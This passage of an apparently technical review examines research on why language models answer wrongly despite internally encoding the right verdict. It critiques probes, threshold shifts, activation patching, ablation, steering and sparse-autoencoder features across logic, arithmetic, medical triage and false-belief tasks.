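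We can also measure how far the threshold is from where it should be. The eight margins have a mean of about 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.1, so their mean is 3.3 standard deviations above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, the mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

The margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so it depends on only one direction in that state and can miss information in others. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers and the margin equals the first. Two valid conclusions produce (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two invalid ones produce (2, −1) and (3, −1). A probe that reads the second number classifies all four correctly. The margins are 2 and 3 for both kinds of conclusion, so no threshold on the margin can separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones.

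Qwen3-0.6B's problem was mostly a misplaced threshold. The 0.076 difference between the probe and the margin suggests that its output direction also failed to capture a little of the verdict.

### Moving the threshold

If the threshold causes the errors, moving it should correct them. Villuri and colleagues chose a threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the other one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. They got the same result without labels by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. A single threshold contains no information about any particular problem, so the improvement must come from distinctions the model was already making.

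Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, with an accuracy of 81.9 per cent. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, but the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. We would expect a much larger rise in AUC if the examples had taught the model logic. They changed the ranking somewhat, as the rankings with and without the examples had a correlation of 0.79. Letting the model reason at length raised its accuracy to 90.2 per cent, more than moving the threshold did, which suggests that the extra computation improved the verdicts themselves.

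Larger models made fewer errors, but not always for the same reason:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when it can only choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

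The 8B model seems worse than the 4B model when both write freely, but 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 replies failed on format, containing neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01 in both larger models.

A probe can still correct some errors. The 4B model got 82 questions wrong, and a probe got 52 of these (63.4 per cent) right. But the probe made 60 errors overall (95.0 per cent accuracy), so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model had answered correctly.

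Villuri and colleagues then varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 combinations whose labels had ordinary meanings, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), but the AUC of the margin changed much less. Much of these models' sensitivity to wording therefore came from a shifting threshold rather than a changing ability to judge the conclusions. GPT-4.1's bias towards "yes" on the left/right problems could have a similar cause, but checking would require its margins.

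### When a new threshold does not help

In the other 30 combinations, the labels were arbitrary. The model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that the margin was higher for the invalid conclusion in 97 per cent of pairs. No threshold on the margin helps, because raising it removes right answers before wrong ones, but swapping the two labels would correct nearly all the errors.

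Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model had the verdict but attached it to the wrong symbol. This is also a surface failure, although it fits none of the three diagnoses. It shows that an AUC far below 0.5 is evidence that the model has information about the verdict.

A maze task gave a very different result. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows moves such as "3 units left, 2 units up", which would take it to (−3, 2). The model has to say whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the coordinates alone didn't show whether a position was correct.

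Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of only 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model computed some of the endpoints but that its output direction did not capture all of that information. The results on the longer paths show that the method can return a negative finding. But that finding applies to a model that answers immediately, and the same model might follow the longer paths if it could write down each position.

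### What a probe has to beat

A probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning, such as by learning features of particular problems. Villuri and colleagues guarded against this by testing each probe on a logical structure absent from its training data.

A probe may also find the right answer from the conclusion alone, because a sentence with an added "not" often sounds implausible even without the premises. When the researchers removed the premises and trained a probe on the model's internal states for the conclusion, it still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. With the premises of a different problem, the AUC was 0.828. Much of the apparent knowledge of logic was therefore sensitivity to how plausible a sentence is.

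The premises mattered most when the false conclusion rearranged the words of the true one. When it swapped who did what to whom, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This is the best evidence that the model checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The margin may also partly reflect how implausible some sentences were, so the repaired accuracy of 81 per cent probably overstates the model's logical ability.

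When a model writes its own answer, visible features of the text can also help predict whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, then tried to predict which were correct. For the 4B model, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUC of 0.947, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without examining the hidden states.

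Unreliable labels can make this problem worse. A program that counts an answer as correct if it shares enough keywords with the reference will accept some long, wrong answers and reject some short, right ones. A probe that detects length will then seem to detect truth, even on new problems labelled by the same program. In the writing task, keyword matching counted 15.7 per cent of the conclusions as correct, but two strong language models acting as judges accepted only 5.5 per cent. Orgad and colleagues also used automatic rules to label most of their datasets, although such rules are more reliable for short factual answers than for whole sentences.

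Difficulty is another confound, because a probe may detect that a question is hard rather than whether the answer is right. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's program will work, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Length therefore doesn't explain the result, but other signs of difficulty might. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

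Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty when answers were compared across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers within questions, so difficulty cannot explain the gap they found.

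### Comparing a probe with the model's own scores

Most claims of hidden knowledge compare a probe with the answer a model gives. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use an example to show why this is not enough in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state is the right answer. The logit for 0 is always 0. The logit for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0, and −1 when it is 1. The model always chooses 0 because its logit is higher. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of the model's errors, but the logit for 1 also identifies the right answer every time, so the logits contain the same information as the hidden state.

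*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer found the right value in 74 per cent of the trials that a model got wrong. The model computes its logits directly from the final hidden state, so the logits may contain the same information.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this possibility on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, by having it remember which task belonged to which name. They trained one classifier on the model's final hidden states and another on the logits of the possible answers. On the fully trained model's errors, they detected no advantage for the hidden-state classifier. The test was weak, however, because both classifiers were close to chance. They were right 14.0 and 18.1 per cent of the time, and guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give 16.7 per cent.

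Hidden states also had small advantages in other comparisons. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.002 to 0.06. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of task and tested on another rarely did better than the logits.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of output score. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled examples to find the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. On factual benchmarks, choosing answers along this direction beat choosing them by the probability of their text by up to 32 points. A stronger output score might have narrowed that gap. When Gekhman and colleagues asked models whether each answer was true, the probability of "True"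 ranked the answers better than the probability of their text did, for every model and kind of question.

A misplaced threshold does not explain every reported gap. Gekhman and colleagues measured how well a score ranks the answers to one question, and adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Their results may therefore reflect knowledge that the output direction does not capture, or the extra training the probe received. Recalling an obscure fact also differs from checking a conclusion, so the logic results may not carry over.

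### Other gaps between internal states and answers

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a large gap between the answers a probe could read from models' internal states and the answers the models gave, and recalibration could not close it. They tested eight models with up to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions from CLADDER, an existing benchmark of causal reasoning. The evidence stated in these questions contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models' YES or NO answers were right between 35.0 and 52.5 per cent of the time.

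Shifting and rescaling the output score hardly helped, so a misplaced threshold was not the main problem. Changing the question to a choice between two arrows labelled A and B, one for each causal direction, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.26 to 0.99. But the labels A and B had reversed Qwen3-4B's answers in the logic test, so an answer format that works for one task can fail on another.

The result with the arrows is good evidence of a surface failure, because the model gave the right answers. The probe's results are harder to interpret because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the right answers in their main test partly coincided with the format of the questions. They also wrote stricter questions that separate causes from associations. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe was always right on these questions, but so were the model's YES or NO answers. This test therefore supports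 the probe but doesn't show a gap between the model's internal states and its answers.

A probe can also detect an error without predicting how it will affect the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes detected these errors with an AUC above 0.98 in every model. The result held on entirely new problems, and the AUC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error that were absent from the training data. But the same probes could not predict whether an error would make the final answer wrong, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53.

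Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying. But they trained the probes to detect errors rather than to predict failure, so a different probe might have done better. The models also answered only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems without planted errors correctly, which left few correct answers for the errors to spoil.

The internal signal itself was wrong in a study of how models grade solutions to mathematics problems. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models solutions that reached the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses made-up principles to assert that there must be 20 trucks, without deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation that was not there.

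All nine models solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. But GPT-5 detected only 51.6 per cent of the faulty solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, detected 83.4 per cent. The difference was much smaller for people, who solved 80.8 per cent of an easier set of problems and detected 74.5 per cent of the faulty solutions. Some of the faults are debatable, though. People did little better than chance when a solution merely left out a step.

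Sun and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at the end of each solution. When the model's verdict on a solution was right, the probe distinguished valid from faulty reasoning with about 89 per cent accuracy. On faulty solutions that the model accepted, the probe's accuracy was below 50 per cent. As the model wrote its evaluation of these solutions, the probe's estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8. Replacing only the final answer with a wrong one reversed the model's verdict in 69.8 per cent of these cases.

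Sun and colleagues conclude that a valid answer overrides the model's internal signal that the reasoning is invalid. The changed verdicts are strong evidence that the final answer influences the model. The probe is weaker evidence, because in its training data the reasoning was valid exactly when the model judged it valid. The probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, which would make it fail wherever that verdict was wrong. A second probe, also trained on the solutions that had fooled the model, still did little better than chance on them. There is therefore no evidence that the model's internal states contain a correct verdict for these solutions, and a new threshold would not help.

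### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A linear probe can miss information that a hidden state encodes nonlinearly. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, which are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for valid conclusions and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for invalid ones. No weighted sum with a single threshold classifies all four pairs correctly. A classifier that multiplies the two numbers can, because the product is positive only for valid conclusions, and the later layers of a model could do the same.

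A probe can also fail because of its training. In one test, Ding and Zhang tried a probe on two kinds of question that it had not been trained on. On one kind, the probe was right only 8.3 per cent of the time, even though the model answered all of those questions correctly and so had the information available.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model dealt with allies and rivals. A truth probe trained only on exchanges with allies failed on exchanges with rivals, but a linear probe trained on both recovered the truth perfectly. "No detectable verdict" therefore means only that a particular kind of probe, with particular training data and at particular layers, found nothing.

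### Why a model may not use what a probe finds

Conversely, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information to produce its answer. In the example where the margin equals the first number of the hidden state, the second number encodes validity perfectly, but changing it would not affect the answer. A hidden state can contain such information as a by-product of other processing.

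*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured both properties for relations such as the one between a category and its members. The researchers could decode the relations in all four models they tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found often had only a weak influence on the words the model predicted.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a starker result for a different type of neural network, which solves Sudoku and maze puzzles. Probes recovered many puzzle features from its internal states, but removing the directions the probes used did about as little damage as removing random ones. The network may have used the same information in a form the probes did not capture.

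## Changing internal states to find where a failure arises

Probes only read hidden states, so to find out which parts of a model produce an error, researchers have to change those states while the model runs. Activation patching works well for this when there are two matched versions of a problem, one the model solves and one it fails. If copying an internal state from the successful run into the failed run corrects the answer, the error probably arises at or before that point.

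### Patching step by step

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, applied this method to questions with an unstated condition. A well-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models answered "walk", although the car has to be there too. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a matched pair. Here the model fails the original question but solves a version with an added sentence that states the condition.
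2. Run the model on the solved version and save its activations.
3. Run it on the failed version, but replace one activation with the saved one, such as the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer. The later layers then run as usual.
4. Measure how far the margin between the two answers moves.
5. Repeat the test with control replacements that should not help.

Suppose the margin of "drive" over "walk" is 4 in the solved version and −2 in the failed one. If the patch raises the failed version's margin from −2 to 1, it recovers 3 of the 6 points between the two versions, and the model now answers "drive".

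In Qwen3-14B, the patch moved the margin towards the right answer by 6.4 on average, multiplying the odds of that answer by about 600. As a control, the researchers put the same saved state into versions where the condition did not apply, and the margin changed by only −0.84. The patch therefore did more than carry over a finished answer of "drive", which should have pushed those versions towards "drive" as well. But the saved state came from a prompt that stated the condition, so the result does not show that Qwen had inferred the condition on its own.

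The same procedure changed GPT-OSS-20B's margin by −0.07. A probe was still 88 per cent accurate at detecting whether the condition applied, and Li, Krishnan and Padman concluded that the model had this information but did not use it. However, their own definition of such a failure requires that a patch can repair it. The probe may also have relied on differences in wording between the versions with and without the condition.

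Controls matter because many disturbances can change an answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies prompts that tell a model to avoid a word, first checks that the patching procedure leaves the output unchanged when nothing is patched. This rules out errors in the procedure itself. A stricter control inserts random activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), activations from a written chain of thought improved a model's answers to 32 mathematical word problems, while random activations did not. Activations from a different problem also helped, though less, so part of the benefit did not depend on the problem's content.

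Disabling a component may harm a model's answers more than disabling random components does, even if that component carries no information specific to the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their values hardly varied between questions, so the model needed them to be active, but they seemed to carry no information about any particular city.

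### Counting repeated words

Some small models miscount ten repeated words. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five models a list of ten apples separated by spaces and asked how many times "apple" appeared. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly.

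Probes could recover the number of apples from the hidden states of all five models. In Llama-3.2-1B, they explained more than 99 per cent of the variation from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh then looked for the layer where the wrong answer appeared, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of the model's leading answer at that point.

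In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number was 12 until the feedforward network in layer 14 changed it to 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top-ranked number became 14 at layer 22 and 10 at layer 24, and then the feedforward network in layer 26 changed it back to 14. Venkatesh concluded that a single block overwrites a correctly encoded count.

The probes and the logit lens only read activations, so Venkatesh also switched off the suspected blocks. In Llama-3.2-1B, this never corrected a wrong answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of nine to eleven apples, and its answers for twelve and fifteen apples changed from 8 to 16. For eight apples, its answer changed from the correct 8 to 7.

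The intervention worked better in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the output of the block in layer 26 with its average output on lists of different words moved the margin towards the right answer at every length tested. The model then answered 11 for both ten and eleven apples, 13 for twelve and 14 for fifteen. The block therefore helps cause the error, but replacing its output did not reliably correct the count.

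There is less evidence that the block overwrites a correct count. Just before the block in Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed 12 for every list tested, from seven apples to fifteen. In Llama-3.2-3B, it showed 10 whether the list had ten, eleven or twelve apples. The probes may have succeeded by detecting the length of the prompt rather than a count, since each extra apple made the prompt one token longer.

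Changing the format gives better evidence that Llama-3.2-3B can count to ten. It answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples, and the block in layer 26 then favoured the right answer instead of the wrong one. The versions with spaces and commas form a matched pair, so patching between them could show which internal state changes the answer, but Venkatesh used ablation instead. Venkatesh also analysed the models' internals with only one prompt per condition, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

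### Mathematical problems that break under surface changes

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, did patch between matched versions. They took 677 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They then counted how often a model solved the original but failed the new version:

| Model | All changes | Names | Number format |
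|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These figures leave out problems that a model failed with the original wording but solved after the change. Some of the failures may therefore reflect general instability rather than harm from the new wording.

Han and colleagues used the logit lens to compare each pair of runs layer by layer and find where the error enters. When the answer became wrong, the two runs first favoured different tokens at an average of layer 9.1 in Mistral, 13.0 in Llama-3 and 17.2 in Qwen. When the answer did not become wrong, they diverged about two layers later. This method only reads activations, and it predicts failure poorly, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61.

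Han and colleagues also calculated the share of later layers in which the difference between the two runs grew. If it grew in 12 of 20 steps from one layer to the next, the score would be 0.6. This score predicted failure better for Mistral, with an AUC of 0.68, but only slightly better than chance for Qwen, with an AUC of 0.56.

The patching experiment used 60 failures from each model. The researchers took the tokens that differed from the original problem and replaced their hidden states with those from the original, one layer at a time. This corrected 43 failures in Llama-3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen. They concluded that the error passes through a narrow pathway in Llama-3 but spreads across many layers and components in the other models.

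The Llama-3 result is causal evidence, but if the patch worked in the earliest layers, a simple explanation is that it effectively restored the original names and numbers, and therefore the original answer. In their study of faulty mathematical solutions, Sun and colleagues found that patching early layers often reversed a model's verdict, because it is similar to replacing the words themselves.

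The results for Mistral and Qwen are surprising for the same reason. An early patch should bring those models close to the original problem too, so the near-total failure may come from how the procedure aligned two versions with different tokens. The analysis also focused on the answer token, although the mistake may have begun in an earlier written step.

In Qwen, ablating (switching off) the feedforward network in one layer corrected 29 of the 60 failures that patching could not correct. But the researchers tried all 28 layers on each problem and counted it as corrected if ablating any one of them produced the right answer. If each attempt had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of producing the right answer by luck, about half the problems would show at least one success, since 1 − 0.975²⁸ ≈ 0.51. The ablation results are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same interventions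 made correct answers wrong.

Han and colleagues then tried to repair the models. They steered them with the average difference between the hidden states for original and changed problems, which corrected 12.2 per cent of failures in Llama-3, 7.2 per cent in Qwen and 5.2 per cent in Mistral. Further training of layers 3 to 5 corrected 11.3 per cent in Llama-3. Directly editing Qwen's weights made its results slightly worse. Patching had worked much better in Llama-3, but it used activations from a version of the same problem that the model had already solved, which a practical repair can't rely on.

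### Errors on longer chains of reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, studied what goes wrong when a familiar procedure needs more steps. They tested four open models on seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and following computer code. The models wrote out their reasoning, and their accuracy fell as the number of steps increased.

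The mistakes clustered in a few kinds of step. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to follow a list of actions and track a result with two possible values. With 50 actions, 78.6 per cent of its errors came from recalling the wrong name, so it was mostly losing its place in the list.

The researchers examined the attention heads at the tokens where these mistakes occurred. With the logit lens, they found that heads in the later layers often contained signals for both the wrong token and the right one. In two such heads, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.47 and the right token 4.33. These activation readings suggest that the right answer was still a candidate when the model made its mistake.

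Interventions support this explanation. Li, Li and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and found several whose removal raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. On new samples for two tasks, removing a single head corrected many wrong predictions and preserved most of the correct ones. It also made the model rely on nearly the same heads as when it was right without the intervention, with an overlap of 93.3 per cent among the top 15.

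Switching off an attention head, like allowing extra thinking time, adds no information about the problem. If the model then corrects its answer, that is better evidence that it already had the ability than a correction made by patching in activations from a solved version, which can add such information.

However, a correction that works at one known mistake may be hard to use while a model is reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues therefore trained a small model to choose which head to switch off. Whenever the main model was very uncertain about its next token, their system switched off each of three heads separately and took a majority vote. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7 to 48.5 per cent.

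When the researchers gave the system the exact location of each mistake, accuracy rose to 61.3 per cent. That figure overstates what a user could achieve, because finding the mistakes required knowing the correct steps. Choosing randomly among the candidate heads worked less well. Blocking the model's first-choice token and drawing another gave little benefit on the 50-action task and lowered accuracy on multiplication, so a second attempt alone does not explain the improvement.

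The method did not help everywhere. Llama-3-8B got none of the multiplication problems right, even when the system had the locations of the mistakes. Its failures may have another cause that removing single heads cannot correct, or the model may lack the ability to multiply such long numbers.

Earlier work on modular addition, the clock arithmetic mentioned in the first section, shows a similar competition in a much simpler network. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 equals 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such sums using a 113-hour clock. The network developed a general method based on waves, but the answers it had memorised earlier interfered with it. When the researchers removed the parts of the output that did not belong to the general method, performance on new sums began to improve at a point in training when the complete network still could not solve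 them. This intervention worked because they had already identified the method in full, which is rarely possible in a large language model.

### Medical errors that interventions did not reliably correct

A study of medical triage, which separates patients who need urgent help from those who do not, gives the most reason for scepticism. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested two models on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 65 of the hazards (45.1 per cent).

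The researchers tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model with an internal layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen.

- Concept steering changed 20 concepts associated with the type of hazard.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each hidden state as a combination of features, only some of which are active at a time. Basu and colleagues set 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of detected hazards.
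- Activation patching, in this study, meant adding the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the last token's hidden state at layer 22.
- "Truthfulness" steering did the same at layer 23, using a direction calculated there.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
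| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Added direction, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Added direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts was no better than changing random ones. Changing the autoencoder features had no effect even at twice the normal level, perhaps because later layers compensated or because the change was too weak. The last two interventions corrected more cases than they spoiled, but only at high strength. At strength 1, the two numbers were equal for each. Truthfulness steering did better than a random direction at strength 5, but the researchers did not complete that comparison at strength 10. The comparison also covers only hazardous cases, so it does not show whether stronger steering caused more false alarms.

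Basu and colleagues conclude that models can encode nearly all the knowledge a task requires without acting on it, and that current methods cannot reliably close the gap. The failed corrections are a useful warning, but the size of the gap is doubtful. An AUC is calculated from pairs of cases, whereas 45.1 per cent is the share of hazards detected at one threshold, so the difference between them does not measure lost knowledge.

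Much of the gap came from the scoring. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "contact your provider" and could miss "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved program raised the number of hazards counted as detected from 65 to 105, or 72.9 per cent, reclassifying at least 40 of the 79 supposed misses.

Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring problem affects the results with and without steering equally, but they also used the original scores to calculate their steering directions. The difference they found between detected and missed hazards may therefore have been partly a difference in wording, between "your provider" and "the patient's provider", which would have little to do with recognising danger.

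Some of the probe's performance may also have come from differences in style or vocabulary rather than medical knowledge. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only who had written the text would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe already had an AUC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, where hidden states still largely reflect the individual words.

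### Features that follow the vocabulary of reasoning

Researchers also often use sparse autoencoders to find features that seem to represent reasoning. They compare each feature's activity on texts with and without written reasoning and keep the features whose activity differs most. Such a feature might represent a step of logic, but it might equally respond to words like "wait" or "therefore", which are common in written reasoning.

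Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by inserting the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. They examined 100 candidate features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The added words activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates across these combinations, including some with fairly small effects. In the seven combinations of model and layer that they analysed most closely, the effect was large for 23 to 66 per cent of candidates.

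The remaining features needed a different test, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature responded to and write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' definition of a reasoning feature.

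The definition is strict because a feature must not respond to the typical vocabulary of reasoning and must stay active through every change of style. A feature that responded to both real reasoning and some of its vocabulary would fail. The results show that a feature's activity on reasoning texts is not enough evidence to call it a reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, so the models may still be able to reason.

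Steering along such a feature also would not show whether it has a role in reasoning. When Ma and colleagues amplified the top three candidates in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent. But amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could disrupt a model's writing even if the feature had no role in reasoning.

### When the intervention changes the mechanism

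Patching and ablation assume that the rest of the model keeps working as usual. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found a case where it probably did not. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in written steps, such as 511 + 30 = 541, and then changed a digit in one step. If the model used the written numbers, changing 511 to 611 should have made it continue with 641.

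Over five kinds of step, the model followed the changed number only 39.3 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers let it continue freely, it explicitly identified and corrected the mistake in 44 of 60 cases. The model may have been using its written reasoning until it detected the error, as a person might, so the low average doesn't show that it mostly ignored that reasoning.

To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues controlled which tokens the model attended to. On one kind of step, the model followed the changed number 21.1 per cent of the time when its attention could adjust freely. When they fixed its attention to patterns from runs without a planted error, the figure rose to 73.3 per cent. With patterns from runs that had a planted error, it was 14.7 per cent, so fixing the attention alone did not cause the increase.

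Changing the hidden states in layers 5 to 19 often made the model follow the new number, while earlier and later changes usually did not. An early change may leave the model enough layers to detect the problem and shift its attention. The experiment is good evidence that the response to an error differs from normal processing. But fixing the attention is also an intervention, so the 73.3 per cent does not directly measure how often the model uses its written steps without intervention.

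Kang and colleagues connect this with earlier findings about backup mechanisms. When researchers switched off attention heads that were important for a task, other heads took over. A component can therefore matter in normal use even though removing it changes little. The opposite error is also possible, because changing a hidden state can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. A successful patch may reveal a way to produce the answer that has little to do with the model's usual one.

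### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A successful intervention also does not identify a unique cause. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out a task) within a small network that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error. It also found more than one valid interpretation of the same circuit.

Yavuz looked for similar alternatives in language models using two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on a question about the first step, whose answer was "France", into a run on the full question. In Qwen3-1.7B, this patch changed the answer from "Paris" to "France", turning a right answer into a wrong one, the reverse of patching's usual direction. Across three small models, the patch made the intermediate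 answer more likely than the final one for 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. Depending on the question, the smallest subset that could change the preferred answer contained one to eight neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, two such subsets had no neurons in common. It would be misleading to call either one "the" place where the answer arises, because the other can have the same effect.

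Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85 to 92 per cent. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer rather than from adding information about France. On a problem the model failed, a patch might likewise make the right answer win only by weakening its rival.

### What a rescue can establish

If replacing an internal state corrects a model's answer, the rest of the model can produce the right answer once that state is in place. This is evidence of a surface failure only if the replacement did not supply the missing reasoning. A state from the end of a successful run, for example, may already contain the solution. The evidence is stronger if the same intervention works on new problems, preserves correct answers and does better than suitable controls.

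If changing an internal state doesn't correct an error, the model may lack the ability, or the researchers may have changed the wrong layer or token, used too weak an intervention, or changed only one component when the error depended on several. To rule out some of these explanations, they can first try the procedure on a failure with a known cause, such as a planted bias towards one answer. If it corrects that failure but not the one under study, the negative result is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, although a different intervention might still succeed.

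## False-belief tests and what small changes to them reveal

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested theory of mind in several language models with two kinds of false-belief story. One was the story about Sam and the bag of popcorn. The other has the same plot as the story about Maxi's chocolate. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. Given the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the", GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 98 per cent to the correct answer, "basket".

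Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks in a later version of the study, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that either such models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it.

Ullman replied with eight altered stories, including the one with the transparent bag. The most telling alteration hardly changes the story about the cat. John and Mark come home together, and the question is where Mark thinks the cat is. The right answer is the box, because Mark put the cat there. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99 per cent. The new question is no harder than the original, so extra difficulty does not explain the error. A model would make this error if it had learned only that characters in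 such stories look in the wrong place.

GPT-3.5 also failed most of the other alterations:

| Change to the story | Sensible answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | No reason to believe "chocolate" | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend Sam trusts tells her the bag contains popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
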